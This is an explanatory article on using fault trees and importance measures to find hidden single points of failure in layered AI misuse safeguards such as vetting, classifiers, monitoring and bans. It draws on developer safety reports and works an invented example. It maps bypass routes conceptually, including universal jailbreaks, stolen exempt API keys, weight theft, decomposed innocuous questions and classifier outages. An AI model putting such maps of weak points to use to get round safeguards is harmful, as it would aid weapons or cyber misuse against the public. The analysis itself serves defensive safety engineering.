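# Finding the Safeguards That Contribute Most to Failure in Layered AI Misuse Defences

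## Layered misuse safeguards and safety cases

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or deters people from using an AI system to cause serious harm, chiefly through biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks on systems that many people depend on. A model that can help a virologist fix a failed experiment, or a security engineer find a flaw in a browser, can also help someone who wants to cause such harm. Developers of the most capable models therefore use several safeguards, called layers, each of which an attacker should have to defeat. Engineers call this practice defence in depth.

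The argument for layering is that failure rates multiply. If each of three layers lets through one harmful attempt in ten (an invented figure), only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. This assumes that the layers fail independently, so that an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other attempt to get past the next.

Real layers can share weaknesses, and some routes to harm bypass a layer altogether. The multiplication also doesn't show which part of the stack would most probably be responsible if the stack failed, which a developer needs to know when deciding how to use one more month of staff time.

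### What the safeguards protect against

A good public example is the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which the AI company Anthropic released in redacted form in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's name for a stricter set of protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed them, though it hadn't established that the model did.

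The ASL-3 stack concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although at launch its classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic's assumed attacker is a person or group with a basic scientific education who wants help making or using such a weapon. Anthropic expects this attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Getting them would typically require a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its restrictions. The main danger is a universal jailbreak, which works for most questions in a field, especially if the answers stay accurate and detailed.

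The main purpose of the stack is to make such jailbreaks rare. Anthropic doesn't aim to stop someone from extracting a single, commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

### The stack in the order an attacker meets it

Account vetting comes first because it decides which of the later layers a user faces. Some organisations have legitimate work that the classifiers would block, and Anthropic exempts them after a manual check. It requires an established relationship, proof that the organisation is legitimate, basic security measures and a history of following the usage policy. Anthropic keeps monitoring exempted users and can switch the classifiers back on for them.

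Everyone else faces a model that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. This training doesn't slow responses, but it is a weak safeguard by itself because, as Anthropic notes, many widely known universal jailbreaks bypass the refusals of most current models.

The next layer, the input and output classifiers, provides most of the protection in the ASL-3 stack. These are separate language models that read the user's prompts and the main model's answers in real time and block the harmful ones. To build them, Anthropic sorted uses into prohibited, permissible but close to the threat, and clearly permissible. It then generated synthetic examples of each category and trained the classifiers on them.

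Anthropic ran a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers, in which participants tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four went on to get answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with a mean of 50. Single answers therefore leaked fairly often, but sustained help was rare and took many hours to extract.

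Those figures don't apply directly to the product, because the deployed classifiers are smaller and Anthropic aimed for fewer false alarms, which it concedes may make them less robust. The release candidate did score 98.3% on a set of attacks from earlier bug-bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for a previous system. But replaying known attacks is an easier test than having people invent new ones, so this score is only partial evidence that the deployed classifiers are robust.

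Once an answer has passed the output classifier, the attacker has it, and the remaining safeguard is detection. Offline monitoring runs more powerful classifiers over the traffic without having to keep up with the conversation, and it can catch jailbreaks that the real-time layer missed. However, Anthropic acknowledges that offline monitors do not allow it to intervene right away.

The next layer is human review and bans. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its most capable broadly deployed model as of September 2026, describes this step. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict its access to the strongest capabilities, or suspend or ban it.

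The last layers deal with attacks that have already worked. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report a universal jailbreak, and it hires firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. These firms also look for leaked API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to access the model. When a jailbreak is found, Anthropic uses a language model to write many variants of it and trains a new classifier on them.

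Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, split by date. Training on variants of the first half cut the attack success rate on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, although deployment could add days. On one set of advanced biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

With all of this in place, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10–20% of days, or fewer. This is the closest the document comes to a failure probability, and it is a judgement. At the upper end, anyone who can search the internet could get past the classifiers on one day in five. The argument then relies on patching, which means that an attacker who needs weeks of help has to keep finding new jailbreaks. The safeguards can also fail without an attacker.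 If the output classifiers go down and the model answers harmful queries during the outage, Anthropic regards this as somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak is in circulation, but worse.

### What changed in 2026

The two companies kept the basic design and extended it to cyberattacks. Vetting had been an exception for a few customers, and the companies made it a way to sell the same model at different levels of restriction.

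Anthropic now releases its strongest model under two names. Claude Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to all users, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, only vetted individuals and organisations can access Mythos directly. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November 2026. Organisations apply for Mythos access through a verification programme for either the life sciences or cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

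Safeguards can pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic began doing this for some queries with the launch described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and it happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in version 5.2, the classifiers block tasks such as penetration testing (trial attacks on a system) and most biology research, and an older Opus model answers instead.

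Early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. They may be, but the drop in blocks doesn't show this, because a laxer classifier would also block less. Help Net Security also mentions that enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without belonging to the cyber programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

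OpenAI went through a similar change with GPT-6 Astra, which it classed in *Path to Astra* (2026) as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to allow advanced cyber work first for a small group of testers and then, for defensive purposes, for members of a vetted tier called Daybreak Blue.

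Admitting a user to Daybreak Blue removes most of the default safeguards' protection against proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that someone could attack a given flaw. On tasks that ask for such an exploit, OpenAI measured a completion rate of 2.4% for Astra under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Other limits stay in force, and on a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

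Users outside the vetted tiers face more layers of automated safeguards than in 2025. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about the content and blocks high-risk answers. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes, and these can pause the answer until a separate check clears it. The model also refuses more often for accounts that look risky.

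Astra alone, without the production classifiers, refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a safeguarded configuration on biology and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%. SecureBio's earlier assessment found that answers to such requests vary a good deal in risk, so the 17% that it failed to refuse aren't all dangerous.

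OpenAI also trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline measures, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is a sensible way to try to make the safeguards independent, but only measuring how often they fail together would show how far it succeeded.

### Technical and administrative safeguards

A technical safeguard works through software, such as a classifier that blocks a request. An administrative safeguard works through people, rules or procedures, such as when someone approves an exemption or acts on an alert. Almost every layer in these two stacks contains both kinds, so the distinction fits parts of a layer better than whole layers.

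| Layer | Technical part | Administrative part |
|---|---|---|
| Account vetting | Applies the right restrictions to each account and monitors exempted ones | Staff check the applicant, grant the exemption and withdraw it |
| Trained refusal | The model declines the request | Staff write the policy that the training follows |
| Input and output classifiers | Block harmful prompts and answers | Staff define prohibited uses and decide how many false alarms to accept |
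| Offline monitoring | Flags suspicious conversations | Someone reads the flags and decides what to do |
| Account review and bans | Scores accounts and runs the automated review | Reviewers examine some cases by hand and apply the enforcement rules |
| Bug bounty and rapid response | Generates variants of an attack and retrains the classifier | Staff judge the report, choose a fix and release it |

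Offline monitoring shows most clearly why the split matters. The software might flag every dangerous conversation and still prevent nothing if nobody reads the flags, or if the person who reads them can't suspend the account. Testing the monitor measures only how well it flags conversations. OpenAI's real-time monitor blocks individual answers without waiting for a person, so it avoids this problem, but the manual part of OpenAI's account review still depends on someone reading the flags and acting on them.

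The evidence that developers publish is lopsided in the same way. Anthropic gives block rates for its classifiers and a time in minutes for its patches. For vetting, it gives criteria and the opinion that abuse of an exemption is unlikely, but no error rate. Procedures fail for their own reasons and are harder to test in bulk, so the missing number doesn't mean that vetting is weak. But nobody outside the company can compare the two kinds of safeguard from what it has published.

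### Safety cases

Developers can use a safety case to argue that a model's safeguards make it fit to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers have published one for misuse safeguards, and Anthropic's ASL-3 document can also serve as an example because it contains the four parts a safety case needs.

The objective defines "safe enough." For ASL-3 it is robustness to persistent attempts at misuse, which Anthropic interprets as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. The company rejected two stricter readings, that it must guard against every path and that its safeguards must be 100% effective.

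The scope is the set of conditions under which the claim holds. Here it covers the weapons that the classifiers target and attackers who need prolonged help. Anthropic accepts that protection is lower against attackers who need only a little guidance.

The argument connects the safeguards to the objective. Anthropic's version goes through seven routes by which an attacker might succeed:

1. using a publicly known universal jailbreak;
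2. discovering a private one;
3. obtaining a private one from someone else, for instance on the black market;
4. exploiting a trusted user's exemption;
5. stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for private use;
6. using a version without safeguards that a thief has made widely available;
7. asking innocent-looking questions that add up to real help.

Anthropic considers the first route the most likely threat and each of the others unlikely.

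The evidence for the steps of the argument in this document is very uneven. Nearly all the measurements (the public challenge, the block rates and the retraining test) concern jailbreaks. They don't apply to the fourth route, because someone who steals an exempted customer's API key doesn't face the real-time classifiers. The safeguards against that route are vetting, the security that Anthropic requires of trusted users, and its monitoring of their usage and of leaked keys. These may be effective, but the reader has to take the company's word for it.

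Anthropic doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophic harm and says that confident figures are not currently feasible. This is defensible for a release decision based on a qualitative standard. With this approach, though, readers can list the seven routes but can't tell which one should be the priority for the next improvement, or which failures in the stack would have to happen together for any route to succeed.

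## Fault trees and single points of failure

A fault tree is a diagram for working out which failures, alone or together, can cause one unwanted outcome. Engineers write the outcome, called the top event, at the top. Below it they write its causes, then the causes of those causes, until they reach basic events, which are failures they don't need to break down further.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing, which soon applied the method to Minuteman, dates it to 1962, while Ericson (1999), in a set of slides on its history, dates it to about 1961 and credits H. Watson and A. Mearns. Most of the rules for drawing a tree are in *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NUREG-0492). NASA adopted the method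 late. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), this result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a malicious user applying for an account, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether the safeguard works, leading to a range of outcomes, some of them harmless. A fault tree instead works backwards from one bad outcome. Each fault tree therefore covers only one top event, which CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, lists among the method's drawbacks. A developer worried about both biological weapons and cyberattacks would probably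 need a tree for each.

An attack tree has an attacker's goal at the top and the attacker's possible actions below. Vukmirovic (2026), a head of information security, compares attack trees with fault trees in the abstract of a conference talk on securing AI agents. On her account, attack trees show the routes to a bad outcome, while fault trees show which routes to close first and how to test whether they are closed. This is a little generous to fault trees, since an attack tree can use the same logic and an analyst can assign probabilities to it too. The more important difference is that the lowest entries in an attack tree are an attacker's actions, while those in a fault tree can also include unintended events, such as an engineer accidentally leaving a classifier off.

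### Gates and the rules for drawing them

Gates connect each event to its causes. Under an AND gate, the upper event occurs only if all the lower events occur. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, a plant loses its on-site DC power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough.

The events below an AND gate jointly cause the event above it, whereas those below an OR gate are more specific versions of it. An analyst can use this distinction to check the tree. For example, "a stranger publishes a jailbreak" doesn't belong directly under an OR gate for "the user evades the classifier", because publishing a jailbreak isn't a form of evading the classifier. The user also has to find the jailbreak, and it has to still work, so these three events belong under an AND gate. Without that gate, the tree would count every published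 jailbreak as a successful attack.

Analysts are also supposed to work down the tree one step at a time, writing only the immediate causes of each event. Vesely and colleagues show why with a pressure tank. A pump fills the tank in 60 seconds. When the pressure is high enough, a pressure switch opens and cuts the current to relay K2, which cuts the power to the pump. If the switch sticks, a timer shuts the system down after 60 seconds of continuous power. The tank seems to have two layers of protection. In the handbook's illustrative figures, the switch and the timer relay each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

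But the timer also acts through K2. If K2's contacts jam shut, the pump keeps running whatever the switch and the timer do. This has a probability of 3 in 100,000 and accounts for 86% of the probability that the tank bursts. Nearly all the rest comes from the tank itself giving way. The most common mistake among students who attempted this exercise was to go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch, and those who did so missed K2.

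An analyst could just as easily jump from "the user got dangerous help" to "the classifier missed something". Two further rules are particularly useful for misuse safeguards. The first is that each entry should state exactly what the failure is and when it counts as one. "Monitoring fails" is too vague, because it could mean that the software missed the activity or that it flagged the activity and got no response. The second is the "No Miracles" rule, which says the analyst can't rely on a lucky breakdown to stop the sequence, such as the attacker's internet connection dropping at the right moment. But if a safeguard would normally stop the sequence, the tree has to include that safeguard's failure.

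### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the stack is simpler than a real one. A developer believes it has three layers: it vets users, a classifier blocks dangerous requests and answers, and monitoring detects misuse so that staff can ban the account. The top event is one determined malicious user getting sustained dangerous help through the developer's service. Because the help has to be sustained, each probability refers to the user's whole campaign, not a single message.

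In the developer's analysis, the user succeeds if vetting admits them (0.5), they evade the classifier (0.02) and monitoring misses the activity (0.2). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.002, or one chance in 500.

An analyst who works down from the top event begins in the same way. The user gets sustained help only if all three layers fail to stop them, so the analyst puts an AND gate under the top event. The analyst then lists every immediate way each layer could fail. For example, a configuration change could turn the classifier off, so that the user doesn't need to evade it, or monitoring could raise an alert that nobody acts on.

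This developer also exempts some organisations from its safeguards. People at an exempt organisation skip individual vetting, the classifier doesn't run on their traffic, and the monitoring system suppresses alerts about them. If staff exempt the wrong organisation, they remove all three layers for everyone there.

| Symbol | Basic event | Invented probability | Layers it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
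| V | Vetting admits the user | 0.5 | Vetting |
| F | The user evades the classifier | 0.02 | Classifier |
| G | A configuration change leaves the classifier off | 0.01 | Classifier |
| M | Monitoring misses the activity | 0.2 | Monitoring |
| R | Nobody acts on an alert | 0.1 | Monitoring |
| X | Staff wrongly grant an exemption | 0.005 | All three |

The tree, written as an outline, looks like this:

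- The user gets sustained dangerous help (AND gate)
  - Vetting doesn't stop the user (OR gate): V, X
  - The classifier doesn't stop the user (OR gate): F, G, X
  - Monitoring doesn't stop the user (OR gate): M, R, X

In one line, the top event is (V or X) and (F or G or X) and (M or R or X).

### Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets

A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. V, F, G and M form a cut set, but G is superfluous because V, F and M are enough without it. A minimal cut set has no superfluous events, so if any one of them doesn't occur, the rest aren't enough to cause the top event.

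To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst writes the tree as an algebraic expression, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication. Two rules differ from ordinary algebra. An event combined with itself is just that event, so XX = X. And if X is enough by itself, adding the alternative "X and V" changes nothing, so X + XV = X, a rule called absorption.

Multiplying out the vetting and classifier branches gives:

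(V + X)(F + G + X) = VF + VG + VX + XF + XG + XX = VF + VG + X

The three products that pair X with something else disappear by absorption. Multiplying the result by the monitoring branch and absorbing again gives:

(VF + VG + X)(M + R + X) = VFM + VFR + VGM + VGR + X

The minimal cut sets are therefore {X}, {V,F,M}, {V,F,R}, {V,G,M} and {V,G,R}. The developer's three-layer picture contains only {V,F,M}.

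The cut set {X} shows that one failure is enough to cause the top event, even though the AND gate directly under it makes it look as if at least three are needed. Vesely and colleagues recommend placing AND gates as near the top of a tree as possible to eliminate single-member cut sets. This is sound design advice, but an AND gate at the top doesn't guarantee that there are none. One of their practice trees has an AND gate at the top and still reduces to the cut sets {C} and {A,B}. They illustrate it with a reactor's water supply, in which A and B are the failures of two parallel pumps and C is the failure of a valve that both pumps depend on.

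### The probability of the top event

The exact method is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of events occurring and not occurring that produce the top event. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines the top event's probability this way, as part of a formal language for asking questions about fault trees. Six events have 64 combinations, 41 of which cause the top event here. Software can add these up easily, but by hand it is shorter to treat the cases with and without X separately.

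If X occurs, which has a probability of 0.005, the user succeeds for certain. If X doesn't occur (0.995), the user has to get past each layer in one of the other ways:

- vetting fails with probability 0.5;
- the classifier fails with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298;
- monitoring fails with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28.

The product of these is 0.00417, so the probability of the top event is 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.00417) = 0.00915, or about one chance in 109. This is more than four times the developer's figure of 0.002. Including the configuration change and the unanswered alert roughly doubles the developer's figure, and including the wrongly granted exemption more than doubles it again.

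A common shortcut is to add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Here they are 0.005, 0.002, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0005, which gives 0.0095. This is slightly too high because it counts some combinations more than once, for example when X, V, F and M all occur. The overcount is small when the events are rare, and Vesely and colleagues remark that extreme precision "is not required (and is not believed!)" in evaluating a fault tree. Both calculations also assume that the six basic events are statistically independent, and a much more serious error could arise if they are not.

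### Hidden single points of failure

A single point of failure is a basic event that causes the top event on its own, or a minimal cut set with one member. Engineers often use fault trees to find these events, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, a page from the engineers' professional association IEEE. Some design standards require that no single failure can defeat a system. Vesely and colleagues point out that this is the same as requiring the fault tree to have no one-member cut sets, which an analyst can check directly.

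A single point of failure is hidden if it is missing from the developer's own picture of the layers, which might be a diagram, a list of safeguards or a safety case. X is hidden in the worked example because the developer's picture shows three layers but omits exemptions. If the developer adds exemptions to the picture, X is no longer hidden, but it remains a single point of failure until someone changes the system.

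Ordinary testing can easily miss an event like X because no component malfunctions when it happens. Vesely and colleagues call this a command fault, in which a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place because it received a wrong signal. In one of their examples, part of a drawbridge rises because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. Similarly, a classifier that skips an account on the exemption list is doing what its engineers intended. A team that attacks the classifier from an ordinary account could test for months without finding anything wrong with the exemption process.

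Drawing a fault tree may not reveal the problem either. The algebra merged the three appearances of X only because they had the same name. Suppose a different team draws each branch. The vetting team writes "user belongs to a trusted organisation", the classifier team writes "classifier disabled for this account", and the monitoring team writes "alerts suppressed". If the analyst treats these as three separate events, each with a probability of 0.005, the tree has 18 minimal cut sets with three members each, so it shows no single point of failure. The calculated probability of the top event is 0.0049, about half the correct value, because the calculation treats one mistake as three that would all have to happen together.

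### How to search for them

The remedy is to look for what the layers have in common before trusting the reduction. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts more often make trees too detailed than not detailed enough. A single valve can have over a hundred parts, and listing them all would obscure the result. But they insist that a tree should show shared supports such as electrical power and cooling water, because these determine which components depend on each other. Misuse safeguards also have shared supports, and the search starts with them.

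1. For each layer, list what it needs in order to work: people, policy text, configuration, outside vendors, and the identity data that links activity to an account.
2. Mark every entry that appears in the list of more than one layer.
3. For each marked entry, work out what would happen to each layer if the entry were wrong or missing. Where the layer would stop protecting, add the failure to that layer's branch, using the same name in every branch.
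4. Redraw the tree, reduce it again, and compare any one-member cut sets with the developer's picture.

For the worked example, the lists might look like this (also invented):

| What the layer needs | Vetting | Classifier | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Staff who check applicants | Engineers who release updates | Analysts who read alerts |
| Policy text | Rules on who may have an account | Definition of prohibited uses | Definition of prohibited uses |
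| Configuration | Exemption list | Exemption list, on/off setting | Exemption list, alert threshold |
| Vendor | Identity-checking company | Cloud host | Cloud host |
| Identity data | Account record | Account record | Account record |

The exemption list appears in every column, and a wrong entry in it disables every layer. This is how the analyst finds X.

The account record is also in every column, but a repeated entry is only a reason to look more closely, and this one is less dangerous. An attacker who takes over an ordinary customer's account gets past vetting, but the classifier and the monitoring still apply to whatever the attacker does with it.

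The definition of prohibited uses supports the classifier and the monitoring. If it omits some type of dangerous work, neither layer would catch a user who does that work. Adding this gap to both branches produces a two-member cut set, consisting of the gap and V. It isn't a single point of failure, but since vetting admits half of all malicious users, it is uncomfortably close to one. (The six-event example leaves it out to keep the tree small.)

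An outage at the cloud host belongs in the fault tree if it can take down the classifier while the model keeps answering. If the outage also takes down the model, the user gets no answers, so it does not enable misuse.

Software can do part of this work. *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) gives a formal test in which two parts of a tree are independent only if no basic event influences both, along with algorithms for checking such properties. The paper applies the method to a tree for COVID-19 infections at construction sites, in which four basic events appear in more than one place. In the worked example, every pair of branches would fail the test because of X. But the software relies on the names the analysts chose, so it would treat one event under three different names as three separate events. People have to match those names themselves, preferably with all three teams in the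 same room.

Vesely and colleagues describe a broader search, which starts from the minimal cut sets. The analyst labels every component by manufacturer, location, maintenance, operators and so on, and picks out each cut set whose members all share a label. Suppose that one operations team approves new accounts, changes the classifier's settings and responds to alerts. The events in {V,G,R} would then share a label. Overworking the team would make each of the three mistakes more likely but not certain, so the team isn't a single point of failure. A shared label is only a sign of possible dependence, and someone still has to judge whether it matters. Vesely and colleagues call this final screening the most difficult and time-consuming part.

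Neither search can rule out a hidden single point of failure. A fault tree contains only the failures the analyst thought credible, and the lists omit any dependency that nobody wrote down.

### Cases that test the definition

X appears in every branch and is a single point of failure, but an event can appear in every branch without being one. Suppose a second employee had to approve separately before monitoring stopped covering an exempt organisation. X would then sit under an AND gate in the monitoring branch, together with the second employee's mistake. It would still appear in all three branches but could no longer cause the top event alone, so counting branches isn't a substitute for reducing the tree.

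Whether a fault tree shows a single point of failure also depends on its level of detail. An analyst could replace X with two events, "the applicant forges documents" and "the reviewer doesn't notice". The cut set {X} would then have two members, and the single point of failure would disappear from the tree, although nothing at the company had changed. This is misleading if the analyst counts the forgery as a barrier, because a determined attacker can be expected to forge documents if necessary, which leaves the reviewer as the only safeguard. Splitting an event is justified only if each part is the failure of a real safeguard.

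An event in two of the three branches is not a single point of failure by this definition. This case is closer to Anthropic's practice, since the company says it keeps monitoring exempted users. If an exemption in the worked example lifts vetting and the classifier but leaves monitoring on, {X,M} and {X,R} replace {X}, and the probability of the top event falls from 0.00915 to 0.00555.

That improvement may be too optimistic. The figure of 0.2 for missed activity was meant for ordinary users. An exempt biology laboratory has legitimate reasons to send many requests that look dangerous, so misuse from its account could be much harder to spot. Where one failure changes the chance of another, Vesely and colleagues define the later event as the failure "given the occurrence" of the earlier one. If monitoring misses 90% of misuse by exempt users (also an invented number), the top event has a probability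 of 0.0087, almost as high as if the exemption had lifted monitoring too. X doesn't meet the definition in this version, but that should give a developer little reassurance.

The top event in the worked example covers only the developer's service, so it excludes an attacker who runs a stolen copy of the model on their own computers. If the analyst widens the top event to include dangerous help from any copy of the model, theft goes under an OR gate at the top of the tree, beside the whole three-layer structure, and becomes a single point of failure. Theft won't appear in the lists of what each layer needs, because it bypasses all three layers. To find it, the analyst has to ask separately whether the top event could happen without the attacker meeting any layer.

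Whether the theft is hidden depends on the developer. Anthropic's ASL-3 document lists stolen weights among its seven routes, but a diagram that showed only vetting, classifier and monitoring would omit them. If an attacker has to defeat several security measures to steal the model, a more detailed tree should replace the single theft event with the combinations of failures that would allow it.

In the last case, the policy describes a layer, such as monitoring, that nobody ever set up. The monitoring branch has then failed before the attack begins, so its failure is certain. The branch drops out of the tree, leaving the cut sets {X}, {V,F} and {V,G} and a probability of 0.0198, more than twice the original.

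The missing layer creates no new single point of failure, so it doesn't itself meet the definition, but it brings the other failures closer to meeting it. If vetting also exists only on paper and every applicant gets an account, the cut sets are {X}, {F} and {G}. Evading the classifier is then enough by itself to defeat the defence, and so is leaving the classifier off by accident. The probability of failure rises to 0.0347, although the developer's diagram still shows three layers. A search for repeated entries wouldn't reveal the missing layer either, but filling in the lists might, because nobody could name the person who reads the alerts.

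## Importance measures

The fault tree for the worked example has six basic events, and a developer with limited staff needs to know which of them to work on. An importance measure is a number used to rank basic events by their effect on the probability of the top event. *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (Lambert, 1975) compares such a ranking to a sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes one input at a time and sees how much the result changes.

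The four common measures all come from three numbers:

- Q, the probability of the top event as things stand, which is 0.00915 in the worked example;
- Q₁, the probability of the top event if the basic event is certain to happen;
- Q₀, the probability of the top event if the basic event never happens.

Take F, in which the user evades the classifier. If F never happens, the classifier fails only when a configuration change leaves it off (0.01), so Q₀ = 0.005 + 0.995 × (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.28) = 0.00639. If F is certain, the classifier gives no protection, and Q₁ = 0.005 + 0.995 × (0.5 × 1 × 0.28) = 0.1443. The same two calculations for every event give this table, in which all the numbers rest on invented probabilities:

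| Basic event | Probability | Q₀ (never happens) | Q₁ (certain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: staff wrongly grant an exemption | 0.005 | 0.00417 | 1 |
| V: vetting admits the user | 0.5 | 0.00500 | 0.0133 |
| F: the user evades the classifier | 0.02 | 0.00639 | 0.1443 |
| G: a configuration change leaves the classifier off | 0.01 | 0.00779 | 0.1443 |
| M: monitoring misses the activity | 0.2 | 0.00648 | 0.0198 |
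| R: nobody acts on an alert | 0.1 | 0.00797 | 0.0198 |

### The four formulas

The Birnbaum measure is the change in the top event's probability between certain failure and no failure:

Birnbaum = Q₁ − Q₀

For F, this is 0.1443 − 0.0064 = 0.138. Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed the measure in the late 1960s. Rausand gives two other ways to calculate it in *Component Importance*, a set of slides for his reliability textbook. One is ∂Q/∂p, the slope of Q as the event's own probability p changes. The other is the probability that the event is critical, meaning that, given how everything else has turned out, the top event happens if this event does and doesn't happen otherwise.

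Vetting is critical when staff have not wrongly granted an exemption and both the classifier and monitoring have failed. The probability of this is 0.995 × 0.0298 × 0.28 = 0.0083, which is vetting's Birnbaum value. The calculation leaves out the probability that vetting itself fails, 0.5, because an event's Birnbaum value depends only on the structure of the tree and on the other events. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, therefore interpret it as a safety margin. A higher value means that less protection is left once that component has failed.

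The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of the risk that passes through an event. In its most useful form, it is the share of the risk that would disappear if the event never happened:

Share removed = (Q − Q₀) / Q

For F, this is (0.00915 − 0.00639) / 0.00915 = 30%. The risk would also rise by 30% if F became twice as likely, as Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) point out in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*. This is because Q is linear in each event's probability when the others are fixed.

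The other two measures are ratios. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is how many times higher the risk becomes if the event is certain, and risk reduction worth (RRW) is how many times lower it becomes if the event never happens:

RAW = Q₁ / Q

RRW = Q / Q₀

For F, RAW is 15.8 and RRW is 1.43. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined both measures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. They intended RRW for choosing which features to improve, and RAW for deciding which features most need maintenance and reliability checks.

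These four are still the standard set, and the *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, lists the same ones. Their names and definitions vary, however. Rausand notes that the literature doesn't define importance measures consistently, and that some authors subtract one from RAW. Bäckström and colleagues use a "risk decrease factor" that is the reciprocal of RRW, so X would score 0.46 on it instead of 2.19. Anyone comparing two analyses should check the formulas first.

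### The values for the worked example

| Basic event | Share removed | RRW | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: wrongly granted exemption | 54% | 2.19 | 109 | 0.996 |
| V: vetting admits the user | 45% | 1.83 | 1.5 | 0.008 |
| F: user evades the classifier | 30% | 1.43 | 15.8 | 0.138 |
| M: monitoring misses the activity | 29% | 1.41 | 2.2 | 0.013 |
| G: classifier left off | 15% | 1.18 | 15.8 | 0.137 |
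| R: nobody acts on an alert | 13% | 1.15 | 2.2 | 0.012 |

The wrongly granted exemption ranks first on every measure, although it is the least likely of the six events. It is the dominant contributor, the single event whose removal would lower the probability of the top event most. The developer's original three-layer picture, which leaves out exemptions, would have given no ranking by share, because removing any one of its three events would remove 100% of the calculated risk.

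The shares in the table add up to 186% because the calculation counts some risk more than once. If a user succeeds because vetting admits them, they evade the classifier and monitoring misses them, then preventing any one of those three failures would have prevented the harm, so the whole of that risk is included in each one's share. Vetting's share is 45%, the two classifier events have 45% between them, and the two monitoring events have 42%. These three figures cover much the same risk, and X's 54% covers nearly all of the rest. A pie chart of the six shares would therefore be meaningless.

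### The cut-set form of Fussell-Vesely

Many analysts calculate Fussell-Vesely from the minimal cut sets instead. They take the probability that at least one cut set containing the event occurs, and divide it by Q. For most events in the example, the result is within half a percentage point of the share removed, but M rises from 29% to 33% and R from 13% to 16%.

The reason is that M and R sometimes happen in the same campaign: monitoring misses the activity, and nobody would have acted on an alert. The cut-set form counts this campaign towards M, even though fixing the monitor wouldn't have stopped the user. The share removed excludes the campaign. Bäckström and colleagues show the same effect with three cut sets, {A,B}, {B,C} and {A,C}. When all three events occur, the cut-set form counts the outcome towards A, although B and C would have caused it without A.

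The two forms differ only slightly here, but F ranks above M by share removed and below it by the cut-set form. The forms give identical results if analysts simply add up the cut-set probabilities, which is why some software and authors treat them as the same. Bäckström and colleagues recommend the share removed for setting priorities because it has a clear meaning and modern software can calculate it exactly. The other Fussell-Vesely percentages in this example also use that form.

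### Why vetting is both second and last

Vetting ranks second by share of risk but last by both Birnbaum and RAW. A manager who saw only one column of the table could reasonably decide that vetting was nearly the most urgent problem or that it hardly mattered, depending on the column.

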